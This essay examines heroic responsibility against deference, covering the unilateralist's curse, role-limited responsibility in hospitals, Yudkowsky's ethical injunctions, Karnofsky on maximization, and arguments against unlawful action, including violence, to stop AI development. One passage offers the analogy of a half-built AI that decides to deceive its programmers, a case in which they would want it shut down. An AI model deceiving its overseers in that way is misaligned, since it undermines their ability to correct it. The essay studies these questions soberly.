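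A single leak is enough to make the file public, and it can't be undone. If forty employees can open the file and each is right 90% of the time, the chance that somebody leaks when nobody should is over 98%. But when she complains that her colleagues own shares in the company, she is claiming that they don't share her aims. If she is right, their silence is poor evidence that the leak would do harm, and a vote among them would partly reflect what they stand to gain. Bostrom and colleagues' remedies would then be much less useful, although she may still have misread the test results. She should look for people who understand the tests and have no stake in the release.

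The forty employees probably don't make independent errors either, since they have read the same memos and trust the same safety team. They will then tend to be right or wrong together, so the chance of a leak is below 98%. This also makes a large majority against her weaker evidence than it looks.

In deciding whether to consult others first, how easily an act can be reversed matters more than how many people could do it. If any member of a choir can book a rehearsal room, someone will sometimes book it unnecessarily, and the others will cancel the booking. Voting on bookings would be more trouble than the mistakes. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* makes a similar exception for acts with small, reversible downsides, and for acts whose downsides fall on the person acting while everyone else benefits.

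### How effective altruists made it a habit

The mathematics covers situations where one person can do something that affects everyone. Effective altruists built a broader caution around it. The EA Forum's entry on the unilateralist's curse took over material from an older glossary, EA Concepts. Its reading list includes the 2016 article, guidance on irreversible decisions, an essay on a virus experiment, and *Framing issues with the unilateralist's curse* (Zhang, 2020), a collection of short posts.

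Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, look at choices the movement could not easily take back. For example, a movement that stays out of party politics can still join a party later, but one that has joined will struggle to look neutral again. They measure a decision's reversibility by how hard it is to go back. Staying where you are preserves the choice, which is most valuable when you expect to learn something that would help you decide. There is little point in waiting if you already know the answer or could never find out.

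Keeping options open is worth less if the best opportunities will soon disappear. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years therefore has less reason to wait than someone who expects it in fifty, though both still have reason to consult other people.

Schubert and Garfinkel also warn about decisions that recur. If a movement has a 2% chance each year of permanently giving up its neutrality, the chance that it will have done so within fifty years is 64%. The arithmetic is the same as for the curse, with years in place of people. Even a movement whose members each think the step unwise will probably take it eventually unless they set up a safeguard.

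Five years before FTX collapsed, they thought honesty was the example most exposed to both problems, because a few people could ruin the whole movement's reputation and the rest might be unable to repair it.

"Considering Considerateness" (Schubert and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) applies similar reasoning to everyday behaviour. It defines being considerate as letting the way other people would like to be treated guide how you treat them. A fundraiser who shares only the favourable evidence about a charity may raise more money this month, but donors who find out will trust her less, and perhaps her colleagues and other charities too. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt think effective altruists have an extra reason to be honest and cooperative, because many people already believe that anyone who judges acts by their results will break promises when it suits them. They suspect that effective altruists should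 be much more honest than ordinary morality requires, which would include volunteering good arguments against their own views.

This advice can conflict with heroic responsibility even over things much smaller than leaks. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt count sending several emails about the same topic as something of an imposition, but the teaching assistant with the fire door has to keep bothering people. They accept that drawing attention to a neglected problem requires some imposition, and that being considerate matters less if the next few years matter most. Being persistent and polite will usually satisfy both norms. Someone who stops following up on an unanswered safety report because of their essay has taken its advice much too far.

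*Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* turns these ideas into career advice. Wiblin and Lempel wrote the first version in 2018 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find careers that do a lot of good. They describe a first-year medical student who starts treating an injured pedestrian in the street. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees him helping and doesn't bother. A well-meaning newcomer can similarly get in the way of others across a whole field, by announcing a project he never finishes or by giving donors such a bad pitch that they refuse to meet anyone else.

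They think this risk is greatest in "fragile" fields, meaning new ones with no settled reputation, where it is hard to tell whether you are succeeding. Global health is comparatively safe, while AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area they recommend. Dalton and Vollmer similarly note in a talk on accidental harm that the first person to speak publicly about AI safety can shape how everyone discusses it afterwards.

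80,000 Hours acknowledges that the people most likely to follow this advice are already cautious, while the overconfident people who need it may not realize it applies to them. It also warns against leaving a problem alone because someone else seems to be handling it, which is close to Harry's complaint. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who discovered in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. He fell out with his colleagues and lost his position, and the hospital gave up handwashing. 80,000 Hours concludes that he should have communicated better and kept on good terms with people. That may be true, but his colleagues were also wrong, and patients died because the hospital listened to them.

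The horsepox experiment is the movement's favourite recent example of the unilateralist's curse. In January 2018, scientists published how they had made horsepox virus, an extinct relative of smallpox, from scratch. No one had made a virus from that family this way before. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) accused them of crossing a red line, because the same techniques would help someone recreate smallpox. A month later, Gregory Lewis's *Horsepox synthesis* (2018) asked whether this was a case of the curse, in which one scientist out of a hundred pursues work that the rest would leave alone.

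Other specialists were less alarmed. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such experiments were technically difficult and would remain so after publication, which limits who could misuse them. The scientists who synthesized the virus had also hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine. The experiment is a clear case of the curse only if other teams could have done it and held back because of the danger. Joshua Lewis and colleagues, who use the same example, say only that others might have refrained. Still, the disagreement among specialists is a good reason to let more than one team decide.

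### Do institutions already solve the problem?

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions already deal with the curse in much of ordinary life. He imagines a researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria. Her software predicts possible side effects, and many rival researchers are doing similar searches. Armstrong says she should almost certainly send the molecule to the next stage, even though someone worried about the curse might tell her to drop it, because drug developers run many later tests to catch dangerous molecules. He makes a similar point about entrepreneurs, most of whom fail. Each is too optimistic, as the curse implies, but society benefits because they try.

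In these examples, a good institution keeps one person from acting alone. The researcher can't put her molecule on the market by herself, so the unilateralist's curse poses little risk in her case. A person unsure whether to worry about the curse can ask whether anyone can still block the action after she decides.

Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them defended their work by citing the usual internal reviews, which were not designed for experiments that might start a pandemic. The company chemists who put lead in petrol in the 1920s faced governments that could barely regulate pollution, so they should have been much more careful themselves. Armstrong put future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, in all three categories.

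Armstrong is less worried about countries cooling the planet by spraying sulphates into the air, because he expects them to negotiate first, as they have over pollution. But a country could start spraying alone, whereas it needs others to cooperate to clean up a shared atmosphere. Bostrom and colleagues also pointed out that national laws don't remove the unilateralist's curse when an act affects other countries. If every scientist obeys her own government, the most permissive government decides for everyone. Existing institutions can also be biased. Armstrong's reassurance is strongest where someone has the power to stop a mistake and a good record of using it.

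Another criticism, made in the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that people bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from doing something, and that they should argue about specific harms instead. That is a reasonable request, because calling a plan unilateral doesn't show that it is bad. Treating the word as an objection in itself gives every colleague a veto, with the results shown in the last row of the table.

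Specific arguments don't remove the curse, however. The enthusiast has already weighed them, and she may be the one person in ten who weighed them wrongly. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests that she ask whether others have already thought of her idea and, if so, why none of them acted on it. If five capable people considered and rejected it, she has strong evidence that she has missed something. If nobody else has thought of it, their inaction is no evidence against it, so she needs to show it to someone.

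## The case for responsibility limited by role

Hardly anyone in a hospital can treat a patient alone. In *I Aten’t Dead* (2013), Scott Alexander, a rationalist blogger who was then a newly qualified doctor, described a workplace so specialised that much of the effort goes into coordinating the specialists. Nearly everyone checks a computer to find out what to do, does it and records it, and other people then use the computer to find out how to react. In a passage that other rationalists later quoted, he described what followed one odd test result. A specialist who has never met the patient recommends a scan he couldn't do himself. A technician performs it with only a vague idea why. A second specialist names a drug, a pharmacist works out the dose, and a nurse who knows none of this gives it to the patient, who improves. Alexander thought a new doctor had to lose some delusions of heroism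 and learn to be a good gear in a vast machine.

A nurse answers for the doses she gives and the symptoms she reports, and she can do both well while thinking the doctor is wrong. People who would limit responsibility by role think a lot of valuable work is like this, and they don't ask anyone to adopt the group's opinion.

### A nurse's doubts

Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, an intensive-care nurse in Ottawa who posted on LessWrong as Swimmer963, took up Alexander's gear metaphor in *A discussion of heroic responsibility* (2014). Harry's speech had become part of her values, and she expected that it would probably make her leave nursing. But she worried about how it would affect her colleagues, who were competent and curious and cared about their patients. She predicted that they would either think she looked down on them and go back to what they were doing, or accept the idea and burn out. She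 decided not to tell them about it, and it bothered her that something she valued might be no use to them.

Dixon-Luinenburg also thought heroic responsibility suited some goals better than others. An inventor has to invent a world-changing technology only once, but nurses have to care for patients on every shift. She wasn't sure anyone could take heroic responsibility for the second kind of goal without giving up nursing to work on root causes.

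In the comments, Dixon-Luinenburg described a patient who weighed 600 pounds and whose heart and kidneys were failing. Drugs to clear the water from his lungs had stopped working, and a higher dose might have destroyed what was left of his kidney function. He was too confused to lie still for dialysis, and sedating him would have weakened his breathing. The doctor put off a ventilator because, for him, it would probably mean six months in hospital. Dixon-Luinenburg expected him to need one anyway and wanted to spare him the days of struggling for breath. He suffered for five days and then went on the ventilator.

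She had hoped to find a treatment that nobody had thought of, but couldn't. She put the disagreement down to values, since she watched the man for twelve hours a day and the doctor saw him for five minutes. A commenter suggested that the doctor's longer experience had taught him to give proper weight to the later months of pain. A stronger sense of ownership would not have settled which of them was right, and might only have made her fight harder.

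Another commenter guessed that if ordinary people adopted heroic responsibility, they would get in one another's way and 99% would quit within a year. He wanted habits and teams so reliable that no patient's health depended on somebody choosing to be a hero. He appealed to "superrationality", which means choosing on the assumption that everyone who reasons as you do will make the same choice. In an invented example, suppose nurses on a ward doubt 100 prescriptions in a year and 10 of those are wrong. If they change the doses themselves, they correct 10 prescriptions and spoil 90. If they call the doctor each time instead, they make 100 phone calls and can catch most of the 10 errors.

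People who keep to their roles can still speak up when something seems wrong. Dixon-Luinenburg noted that pharmacists ring doctors about orders that look wrong, and that nurses can refuse to give a treatment they think unsafe. These checks work only if people use them. A nurse on a night shift who notices a high dose may not ring the doctor if he belittled her the last time she called.

Roles can also stop people from helping when they easily could. In Scientific American's *Because I work in a hospital, I can’t help you*, the writer, a hospital worker, explains that each team looks after its own patients and that departing from this could harm them. The writer then realises that they could do more for the same people if they met one block away.

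One critic of Harry's speech proposed "subsidiarity" as a better guide. Under this principle, everyone is responsible in a different way. The person best placed to deal with a problem acts first, and others support her unless she can't do the job. For example, a nurse who doubts a diagnosis might ask the doctor what she should expect to see if it is correct. If she doesn't see it, she has a reason to call him back that he will recognise.

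The same critic considered a case in which following procedure failed terribly. An assistant football coach at Penn State University saw Jerry Sandusky, a former coach, abusing a boy. He told his superiors, and did nothing more when little came of it. The critic thought he lacked a sense of when the system might fail, and should have known that organisations seldom act against their high-status members. Any decent person with that sense, the critic thought, would have felt responsible without needing a speech. This is a good account of what went wrong, but it concedes much of Harry's position, because somebody who watches for her institution's failures and is ready to act on them already does more than her role requires.

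### Sidekicks

Dixon-Luinenburg returned to the subject in an essay on the importance of sidekicks. At a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, the instructor had described having an "aura of destiny", which roughly meant seeing yourself as you will be in 25 years, once you have saved the world. Dixon-Luinenburg found that this didn't fit her. When a friend suggested that she might be like Samwise, the loyal companion who gets Frodo to the end of his quest in *The Lord of the Rings*, she recognised herself at once. If someone convinced her that their work was valuable and that they were the right person to do it, she would make sure they succeeded.

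She suspected that the community's focus on heroes drove people like her away. Others had told her, in effect, that she owed it to the world to become ambitious, which she thought was unkind and untrue.

Yudkowsky endorsed the essay and apologised for any part he had played in making people focus too much on heroes. He wrote that each hero needs many people who aren't heroes. He wanted to affirm those people, but felt it might not be his place because he hadn't made the same sacrifice.

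A good sidekick still takes on much of what Harry asked of Hermione. Sarah Constantin, another rationalist writer, pointed out that Sam stands up to Frodo and keeps the mission going when Frodo is ruining it. A sidekick mainly gives up the choice of mission, so she needs to judge people well. johnswentworth made a similar point about employees who don't want to lead. He thought the most valuable ones take heroic responsibility for their assigned tasks, so that the owner never has to think about those tasks again.

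A commenter who disliked the whole vocabulary feared that self-described heroes would exploit self-described sidekicks. Dixon-Luinenburg replied that she craved being useful, and compared the danger to accepting every overtime shift until she was working 70 hours a week. The comparison is less reassuring than she meant it to be, because a hospital has a rota and a manager to limit overwork, and a hero's assistant may have to rely on the hero for that.

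### From responsibility to control

Dixon-Luinenburg worried about what the heroic ideal does to people who adopt it, but Benjamin Ross Hoffman, in his 2017 blog post *Against responsibility*, was more worried about what those people then do to everyone else.

Hoffman starts with a belief he found among the effective altruists around him, that each of them is personally responsible for everything that happens. Someone who believes this can't regard her money as her own, because the price of a cup of coffee could have fed a poor family for a day. But other people also spend money badly. In his example, Alice gives to the Society to Cure Rare Diseases in Cute Puppies, and Bob gives to the Against Malaria Foundation. An onlooker who cared only about results would rather Bob had the money. If Bob has given up any special claim to his own coffee, he has no principled reason to respect Alice's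 claim to her donation. He may leave it alone because he likes to be nice, or because she would resist, but he no longer thinks the decision is hers.

Bob will then tell her a simple story that will produce the right donation, because the full facts might lead her to do something wasteful. Hoffman thinks this ruins language for everybody. If a campaigner wants people to give and so says that a few hundred dollars will save a life, his listeners learn that he wants them to give but nothing reliable about what saving a life costs. Bob will also collect money and influence before he has any plan for them, because he thinks they are safer with him.

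His strategy is now to gain control first and do good with it afterwards. The first half of that plan attracts people with all sorts of aims. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* points out that villains can be as determined as heroes, and Hoffman's argument implies that they will also use the same methods and compete for the same power. Most of the people competing will lose, and their effect on the world will then be whatever they did while trying to win.

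Hoffman thinks this explains two seemingly opposite kinds of effective altruist. Some seek power and feel entitled to deceive people in the process. Others try to weigh the consequences of every small act, fail, and live in constant anxiety until somebody tells them how much is enough. The anxious ones want someone to tell them what to do, which makes them useful to the ambitious ones.

The argument is weakest at its first step, from responsibility to control. The woman who wants a safe crossing on her street needs the council to build one, but she doesn't need to run the council. Anyone who cares about a result has reason to take over a decision only if the improvement would outweigh the harm done by taking over. Hoffman thinks that harm is enormous, since it includes lost trust, wasteful conflict and all the useful things other people would have done if left alone. A person who aimed at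 the best results would count those losses and usually leave Alice in peace. One of his readers said much the same, and added that philosophers have long had a theory, rule consequentialism, on which people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone adopted them.

So Hoffman also needs to claim that people who feel responsible for everything tend to underrate what others will do without them. This psychological claim is plausible, but his main evidence is his own experience of the movement. He admits that he is far from sure and that many effective altruists don't fit the description. One of his public examples is also weaker than it looks. He criticises GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, because its impact page counts the money it has moved and ignores what the donors would otherwise have done with it. But he concedes in a footnote that GiveWell does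 consider this in its fuller annual report, and finds that about half the money would have gone to other charities.

His worry is a stronger objection to responsibility for the whole world than to responsibility for a chosen problem. The car dealer can ignore the bakery next door, but for someone responsible for everything, any decision anyone makes could be her own failure.

Hoffman's remedy is modest. When people ask him where to give, he introduces them to others who might interest them or suggests ways to think about the choice, and usually stops there. One reader preferred more direction. He had money to give but no time for research, and was glad that GiveWell would tell him where to send it. His case is very different from that of Bob and Alice, because he had asked for the advice and trusted GiveWell partly for its openness about its failures.

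### What people say it cost them

Taken literally, Harry's speech implies that each person is to blame for every death on earth. One commenter on the nursing post estimated that about 1.8 people die each second, and advised people to save as many as they could, starting with the easiest.

The critic who proposed subsidiarity had an anxiety disorder and estimated that 10% to 18% of adults do. The critic argued that such people already struggle to stop blaming themselves for things they can't control, and that telling them everything is their fault gives them no idea what to do next. Another commenter who had fought the same tendencies came to the opposite conclusion, saying that Hermione's trust in the authorities would have been "a recipe for insanity" for them because the authorities kept letting people down. This commenter had stayed sane by treating institutions as useful tools and seeing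 excessive responsibility as another form of irresponsibility.

A third person spent days looking for a way out of a friend's approaching crisis, and the one they eventually found was a terrible idea. They wrote that they had needed permission not to be a hero. Their account resembles that of the man whose friend threatened suicide.

Yudkowsky answered Dixon-Luinenburg with a happier story. His partner became depressed every winter, so she had gone to Chile for the sun, and he had ordered 25 bright bulbs to build an artificial sky for her return. The bulbs had not yet arrived. He said he wouldn't have tried either remedy without his strange idea of responsibility, and that he didn't see other people with the condition going to such lengths.

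These testimonies come from people who chose to comment on essays about the subject, and nobody counted how many readers the speech harmed, helped or left unchanged. People prone to guilt may be both the most likely to be harmed by it and the most likely to comment. The testimonies do show how the harm can happen. Harry's wording sets no limit on responsibility, so a manipulative friend can always demand more of someone, and anxious people can always demand more of themselves.

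*Does Somebody Have To*, a speech for the rationalist community's winter gathering, Secular Solstice, tells listeners that when they don't volunteer, someone else sometimes will. It urges them to ask for help before taking responsibility for the world's problems. The speaker would still be sad if anyone gave up heroic responsibility, since sometimes nobody else will do the job. The advice depends on having friends who help, whom the speaker contrasts with classmates who leave one person to do all the work on a school project.

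### Heroes or better institutions

In 2026 an organiser of the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship proposed a strategy for AI safety called "Path to Victory". It assumes that a few people can take heroic responsibility for the whole problem and most can't. The organiser therefore argues that most people should pick one thing, do it well, and be honest about what they have left undone, so that the few can see the gaps and combine everyone's work into a plan.

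The organiser asked ChatGPT for the sharpest criticisms and printed them below the proposal. The first was that the scheme encourages grandiosity by inviting people to wonder whether they are among the few serious enough to take responsibility for everything, in a field where overconfident people acting alone are already a danger. It also lets talk of heroes replace the checks and procedures that would catch such people's mistakes. A further criticism was that relying on people's honesty won't reveal the gaps, because people gain by seeming to have their area covered. The field would do better with independent reviews, a public list of who is handling what, and regular searches for problems that nobody has taken on.

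A chatbot wrote these objections on request, so they aren't evidence of what people in AI safety think. The organiser had more sympathy with a different complaint, that the plan would have been great in 2022. The objections are still good. The teaching assistant did well to check on the stuck fire door, but a school that inspects every door each month doesn't have to rely on a teaching assistant to do so.

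But someone has to set up the inspections, and often no one has been given that job. One defender of Harry's speech said that if Harry cared most about improving hospitals, heroic responsibility would require him to do whatever improved them most effectively, even if the work was quiet or dull. The organiser also accepted that a person can take heroic responsibility for one part of a problem, which makes the division between heroes and everyone else much less sharp.

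### Delegating the work

Defenders of heroic responsibility say critics confuse being responsible for a result with doing all the work. A nurse must eat to keep her patients safe, but she doesn't grow her own wheat. She trusts farmers and bakers as far as their record deserves. If someone she relied on lets a patient down, she doesn't only blame them, but also asks why she trusted them so much. One defender went further, arguing that if disrupting the hospital's work to argue would do more harm than good, heroic responsibility requires her to keep quiet and watch a colleague make a mistake.

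On this reading, a heroically responsible nurse and a dutiful one behave almost identically on a good ward. On a bad ward, the heroically responsible nurse keeps looking for someone who will listen, while the dutiful one stops after filling in the form.

The advocate of subsidiarity replied that people should judge advice by what its hearers do with it. "Get the job done no matter what" sounds like an order to do it yourself, and Harry, who says it, expects very little of the adults around him. A defender of heroic responsibility answered that most people think harder about a problem when they know any failure will be their fault. Both relied only on introspection and a few examples. A new nurse probably needs some of that pressure, but she also needs to know whom to call at night and whom to call next if that person doesn't answer.

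## The case for large aims within fixed rules

Probably the most common way to reconcile heroic responsibility with deference is to let people aim as high as Harry wanted Hermione to, provided they keep a few fixed rules, usually against fraud, violence and deceit. A nurse could disagree with the whole ward and keep calling until somebody listened, but she would still refuse to forge the doctor's signature, even if she believed, perhaps rightly, that a forged prescription would save her patient.

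kuhanj wanted something like this when he asked effective altruists to recover their boldness but rule out violence. The fullest argument for it comes from Yudkowsky, who set it out in 2008, two years before he began publishing Harry's story.

The view needs an argument because many people who hold it judge actions by their results. To them, keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good can look like superstition. The alternative is naive consequentialism, or doing whatever your own estimate favours without allowing for error, bias or the value of rules. Yudkowsky argues that even someone who cares only about results should reject naive consequentialism.

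### Corrupted hardware

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky starts with revolutionaries who overthrow a corrupt ruler, sincerely expecting to do better, and then become corrupt themselves. He attributes this to evolution, which gave people both a tendency to feel righteous about taking power and a tendency to use it for their own benefit. A person can therefore sincerely believe that everyone would be better off with her in charge, but her sincerity is very little evidence that she is right. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware".

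In standard decision theory, people estimate the results of each option and pick the best. The theory doesn't account for estimates that are biased in the same direction whenever people stand to gain. Yudkowsky proposes identifying the conclusions this bias tends to produce and ruling them out in advance, for example by forbidding yourself to cheat to gain power, even for the good of the tribe. He words the rule to cover cases where cheating really would help the tribe. If it covered only cases where cheating *seems* to help, everyone tempted to cheat would answer that in their case it really does.

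He regards this as consequentialism applied to ways of thinking. People who let themselves think that the ends justify the means do terrible things, so someone who cares about results should avoid thinking that way.

A philosopher might object with a thought experiment in which a runaway train will kill five people unless you push one person into its path, and it is stipulated that pushing will certainly work and nothing else will. Yudkowsky replies that no human can be in that position, because no human can trust their own certainty about such a thing. He would allow a society of trustworthy AIs to push the person, but would not allow himself to. He then admits that this reply is a dodge, since people are sometimes forced to make such choices. Every legal system, for example, accepts that catching the guilty will mean imprisoning some innocent people.

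So he doesn't think the prohibitions are right in themselves. Creatures with a different bias would need different rules. He imagines minds that overestimate the harm they do to others whenever they benefit themselves, and would suffocate for fear of using someone else's oxygen. They would need a rule telling them to help themselves even when it seemed wrong. Some of the anxious readers of Harry's speech may be closer to these creatures than to the revolutionaries.

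The argument depends on the claim that people misjudge in their own favour, and do so more when they stand to gain power or money. It doesn't depend much on the evolutionary story, which Yudkowsky asserts without evidence. An early commenter raised the better objection that rules designed to correct a bias would be unlikely to match a society's existing laws and customs. Yudkowsky partly agrees, and wrote within the week that he had needed to make his own ethics much stricter than anything his parents taught him.

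### "I am the exception"

That remark comes from *Ethical Injunctions*, which Yudkowsky published on 20 October 2008. He uses the term "ethical injunction" for a rule against doing something even when it is the right thing to do. Such a rule makes sense because the person deciding can't directly see that an act is right. She can only conclude that it is, and some conclusions of this kind are wrong more often than they are right.

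He compares her to a half-built AI that decides to deceive its programmers. Such a decision probably means that the programmers got its goals wrong, so they would want it to shut down at once. They would not want it to consider first whether shutting down was a good idea, because a faulty machine would misjudge that too.

He gives no figures, but invented ones can show how the argument works. Suppose 10,000 people with good causes each face a moment when fraud looks as though it might help, and in 10 of these cases it would do more good than harm. Suppose too that people judge these cases well, recognising 90% of the real exceptions and mistaking only 5% of the other cases for exceptions.

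| | Fraud would help | Fraud would do harm |
|---|---|---|
| People in this situation | 10 | 9,990 |
| People who conclude "I am the exception" | 9 | About 500 |

Suppose about 10,000 people consider whether they should commit fraud. About 500 of them, or 5%, wrongly conclude that they should, and 9 conclude the same thing correctly. Fewer than 2% of the people who are convinced are right, but the others feel just as sure and find their arguments just as good. If everyone thought much harder and cut the error rate to 1%, about 100 people would still be mistaken, compared with the 9 who were right.

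The result arises mostly because real exceptions are rare. If fraud helped in 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, 900 people would correctly conclude that they were exceptions and 450 would do so wrongly, so someone convinced they were an exception would be right two times in three. The argument therefore supports fixed rules only for acts that are almost never justified. For example, a man driving his bleeding daughter to hospital can break the speed limit without worrying that corrupted hardware has distorted his judgment.

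Yudkowsky makes the same point with a lottery. Every draw has winning numbers, but that doesn't justify buying a ticket. Similarly, he allows that robbing a bank might sometimes serve the greater good, but denies that the robber could know it.

Yudkowsky anticipated, and rudely dismissed, the reply that someone who knows these arguments could add them to her calculation and rob the bank only if robbery still came out ahead. She would be doing the new calculation with the same brain and even more reason to want a particular answer. He had also noticed that people who thought they had outgrown their ethics always wanted to loosen them, although someone who honestly reconsidered her rules should sometimes find them too lax. He allowed that a person might eventually become wiser than her ethics, but thought she should not try to find out while tempted.

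His second reason for fixed rules is that some acts occasionally go wrong on a scale the person never considered. Several people had urged him to lie about the Singularity, the expected arrival of machines smarter than humans, to win more support. A liar has to defend the lie against every fact that might expose it, and then against people's methods of finding facts. The liar may get away with it several times before losing more in one failure than he ever gained.

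Many of the gains from breaking a rule also exist only because people usually keep it. LessWrong's *Ethical Injunction* page gives the example of a man who confesses to a priest that he is planning a murder. The priest could save a life by going to the police. But the man confessed because priests don't report confessions, and if they made an exception for murder, would-be murderers would stop confessing and priests would have nothing to report. The AI-company researcher with the alarming test results is in a similar position. She can read the file because the company trusts its staff to keep it confidential, and after a leak the company may not let the next researcher see such a file. A single leak might still be worth it, but she should take that loss into account.

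Yudkowsky also tells a story that is hard to reconcile with his own rule. During the Second World War, a civilian ferry was due to carry heavy water, which German scientists needed for their atomic research, across a Norwegian lake. Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs slipped aboard, and the watchman caught them. They said they were hiding from the Gestapo, and he agreed to ignore their presence. Haukelid considered warning him, decided that this might endanger the mission, and shook his hand instead. The saboteurs sank the ferry, and eighteen people died.

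Although Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, he writes that he can't say a word against Haukelid. Yet a paragraph earlier, his example of an ethical injunction was never to murder an innocent person who has helped you. He ends by doubting that he could endorse any rule that bound people in every conceivable situation. Haukelid, however, was a commando in a war between states and answered to commanders, so he was not relying only on his own judgement.

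### A movement that maximises

Yudkowsky was mostly writing about one person and her temptations. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and by then one of effective altruism's main funders, asked what happens when thousands of people aim to do as much good as possible (*EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, 2022).

He argues that people who maximise one thing will sacrifice everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless they are sure they have picked the right thing. Effective altruists want to maximise good, but they can't define it or measure it reliably, and they disagree about what it is. Some think the future will be better the more people it contains, and others think nearly the opposite. If both camps pursued their aims without restraint, each would have reason to sabotage the other.

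Karnofsky is just as worried about honesty. Many effective altruists are drawn to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. People who have thought hard about this view disagree about whether it requires keeping a promise that has become inconvenient. Karnofsky imagines that 80% of the movement's utilitarians decide they should be honest and 20% decide they shouldn't. The movement would then have an unusually large number of deceivers, and the honest majority would have less reason to stay honest, since honesty works better when other people practise it.

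A defender of maximising can reply that all this shows only that people should maximise *correctly*, taking trust and reputation into account. Karnofsky suspects that correct maximising would avoid these troubles. But he doubts that anyone can persuade nearly everybody to maximise this way, and a minority of bad actors is enough to do the damage. People also spread effective altruism as a message, and promoting a goal can work against it. For example, a teacher may be right that the best students work out their own revision schedules, but still get worse results by telling the whole class.

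Karnofsky thinks honesty is partly good in itself, and would be uneasy with an argument for lying even if he couldn't find a flaw in it. He and Yudkowsky recommend much the same conduct, but Karnofsky's view still gives a person a reason not to lie even if she has somehow proved that her lie will work.

Karnofsky relied less on rules than on people's moderation. Most effective altruists, he observed, take a job with an unusual mission, give away an unusual amount of money, and otherwise behave much as they would have done anyway. One reader thought he had the danger backwards, because most of the pressure on effective altruists already pushes them towards moderation, since they want friends and a normal life and don't want to look strange. Two months later FTX collapsed, and Karnofsky wrote afterwards that he would make the passage about moderation less reassuring.

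### When the alternative is extinction

Suppose a company is about to switch on a machine that will kill everyone, and one burglary would stop it. Someone who refuses to commit the burglary because she has a rule against it seems insane. She adopted the rule because people are better off when everyone keeps it, but keeping it here would let everyone die. Anyone who thinks extinction is likely has to face this objection to fixed rules, and Yudkowsky thinks extinction is very likely.

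He said so most starkly on 1 April 2022, in a post announcing MIRI's new strategy, "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fools' joke, but nearly all the rest was serious. A critical reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, lists the post's main claims: humanity is very probably doomed, people should do whatever most improves the log odds of survival, and the way to do that is to think of themselves as dying with dignity. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains that people who believe nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing, or spend their salaries on pleasure, so they need an aim they can still make progress on.

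Measuring the chance of survival in log odds matters to someone thinking of breaking the rules. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying, and equal steps on a logarithmic scale multiply the odds by the same factor. A fall from a 1% chance of survival to 0.5% therefore counts about as much as a fall from 67% to 50%, because each roughly halves the odds. In ordinary percentages the first loss looks trivial, and a desperate person may feel that she has nothing left to lose. In log odds, she could lose as much by being reckless as people in a far more hopeful world could.

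One desperate reader wrote that a cornered rat should always fight, and that people should break moral rules for even a one-in-100,000 improvement in the odds of survival. Others replied that people are bad at judging such tiny improvements and often mistake a harmful plan for a helpful one. One of them added that even if breaking the rules worked, everyone would almost certainly still die, and the people gathering resources and watching for a stroke of luck would have lost their good name.

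Another commenter suspected the rule-keepers of motivated reasoning, writing that it is easy to stop looking for side effects once you have found enough to support the rule you were already comfortable with. That seems fair, since a bias can favour caution as well as rashness, as it did among the doctors who rejected handwashing.

In the invented example of the 509 people, the 500 harmful frauds outweigh the 9 useful ones unless a useful fraud does more than about 55 times as much good as a harmful one does damage. That ratio seems high when the stakes are ordinary, but low if a useful fraud might save the human race.

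But mistaken rule-breakers can also endanger the human race. Suppose each of the 9 people who are right raises humanity's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, while each of the 500 who are wrong lowers it by 0.01. Together they add 0.9 points and subtract 5, for a net loss of 4.1. Valuing survival at eight billion lives, or at all the generations to come, doesn't change which is larger, because it multiplies the gains and losses equally. If each mistake lowered the chance by only 0.001 points, however, the group would produce a net gain of 0.4. Extreme stakes therefore don't settle the matter for either side, because the result depends on how much damage mistaken rule-breakers do to their own cause.

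### Would breaking the rules work?

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He argues that unlawful violence cannot save the world from AI, so nobody has to choose between saving the world and behaving decently.

Yudkowsky points out that a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in every other country too, so a ban has to hold everywhere. Stopping any one person or company would not be enough. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close his laboratory, Google would replace him. If a whole company failed, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. Stopping 5% of the research would save no one and would only delay everyone's death slightly. Yudkowsky compares an attacker who tries to stop the research to a parent who kills puppies because her child has cancer, which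 won't cure the child however desperate she is.

This answers the objection while accepting its premise, because someone who believes extinction is at stake has every reason to want a plan that works. Several readers still thought Yudkowsky had overstated his case. One argued that if a leading laboratory closed, the world might gain months in which to pass a law or make a technical breakthrough. Yudkowsky himself allows for a short delay. Another reader thought it was safe to claim that individual violence achieves less than peaceful work, but not that it achieves nothing.

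The case against violence then depends on whether it harms the cause more than the delay helps. Yudkowsky says that statistics favour nonviolent movements but doesn't cite any. One commenter who had reviewed the research on protests thought it 80% likely that violent protests don't work, but only 40% likely that they backfire. They were 90% confident that peaceful protests do work, and had found no good direct evidence about movements that mix the two. Others replied that violent movements that win can shape how their history is written, and that few academics would want to publish evidence that violence works. So there is reasonable evidence that violence does little to help a movement, but much weaker evidence that it does harm.

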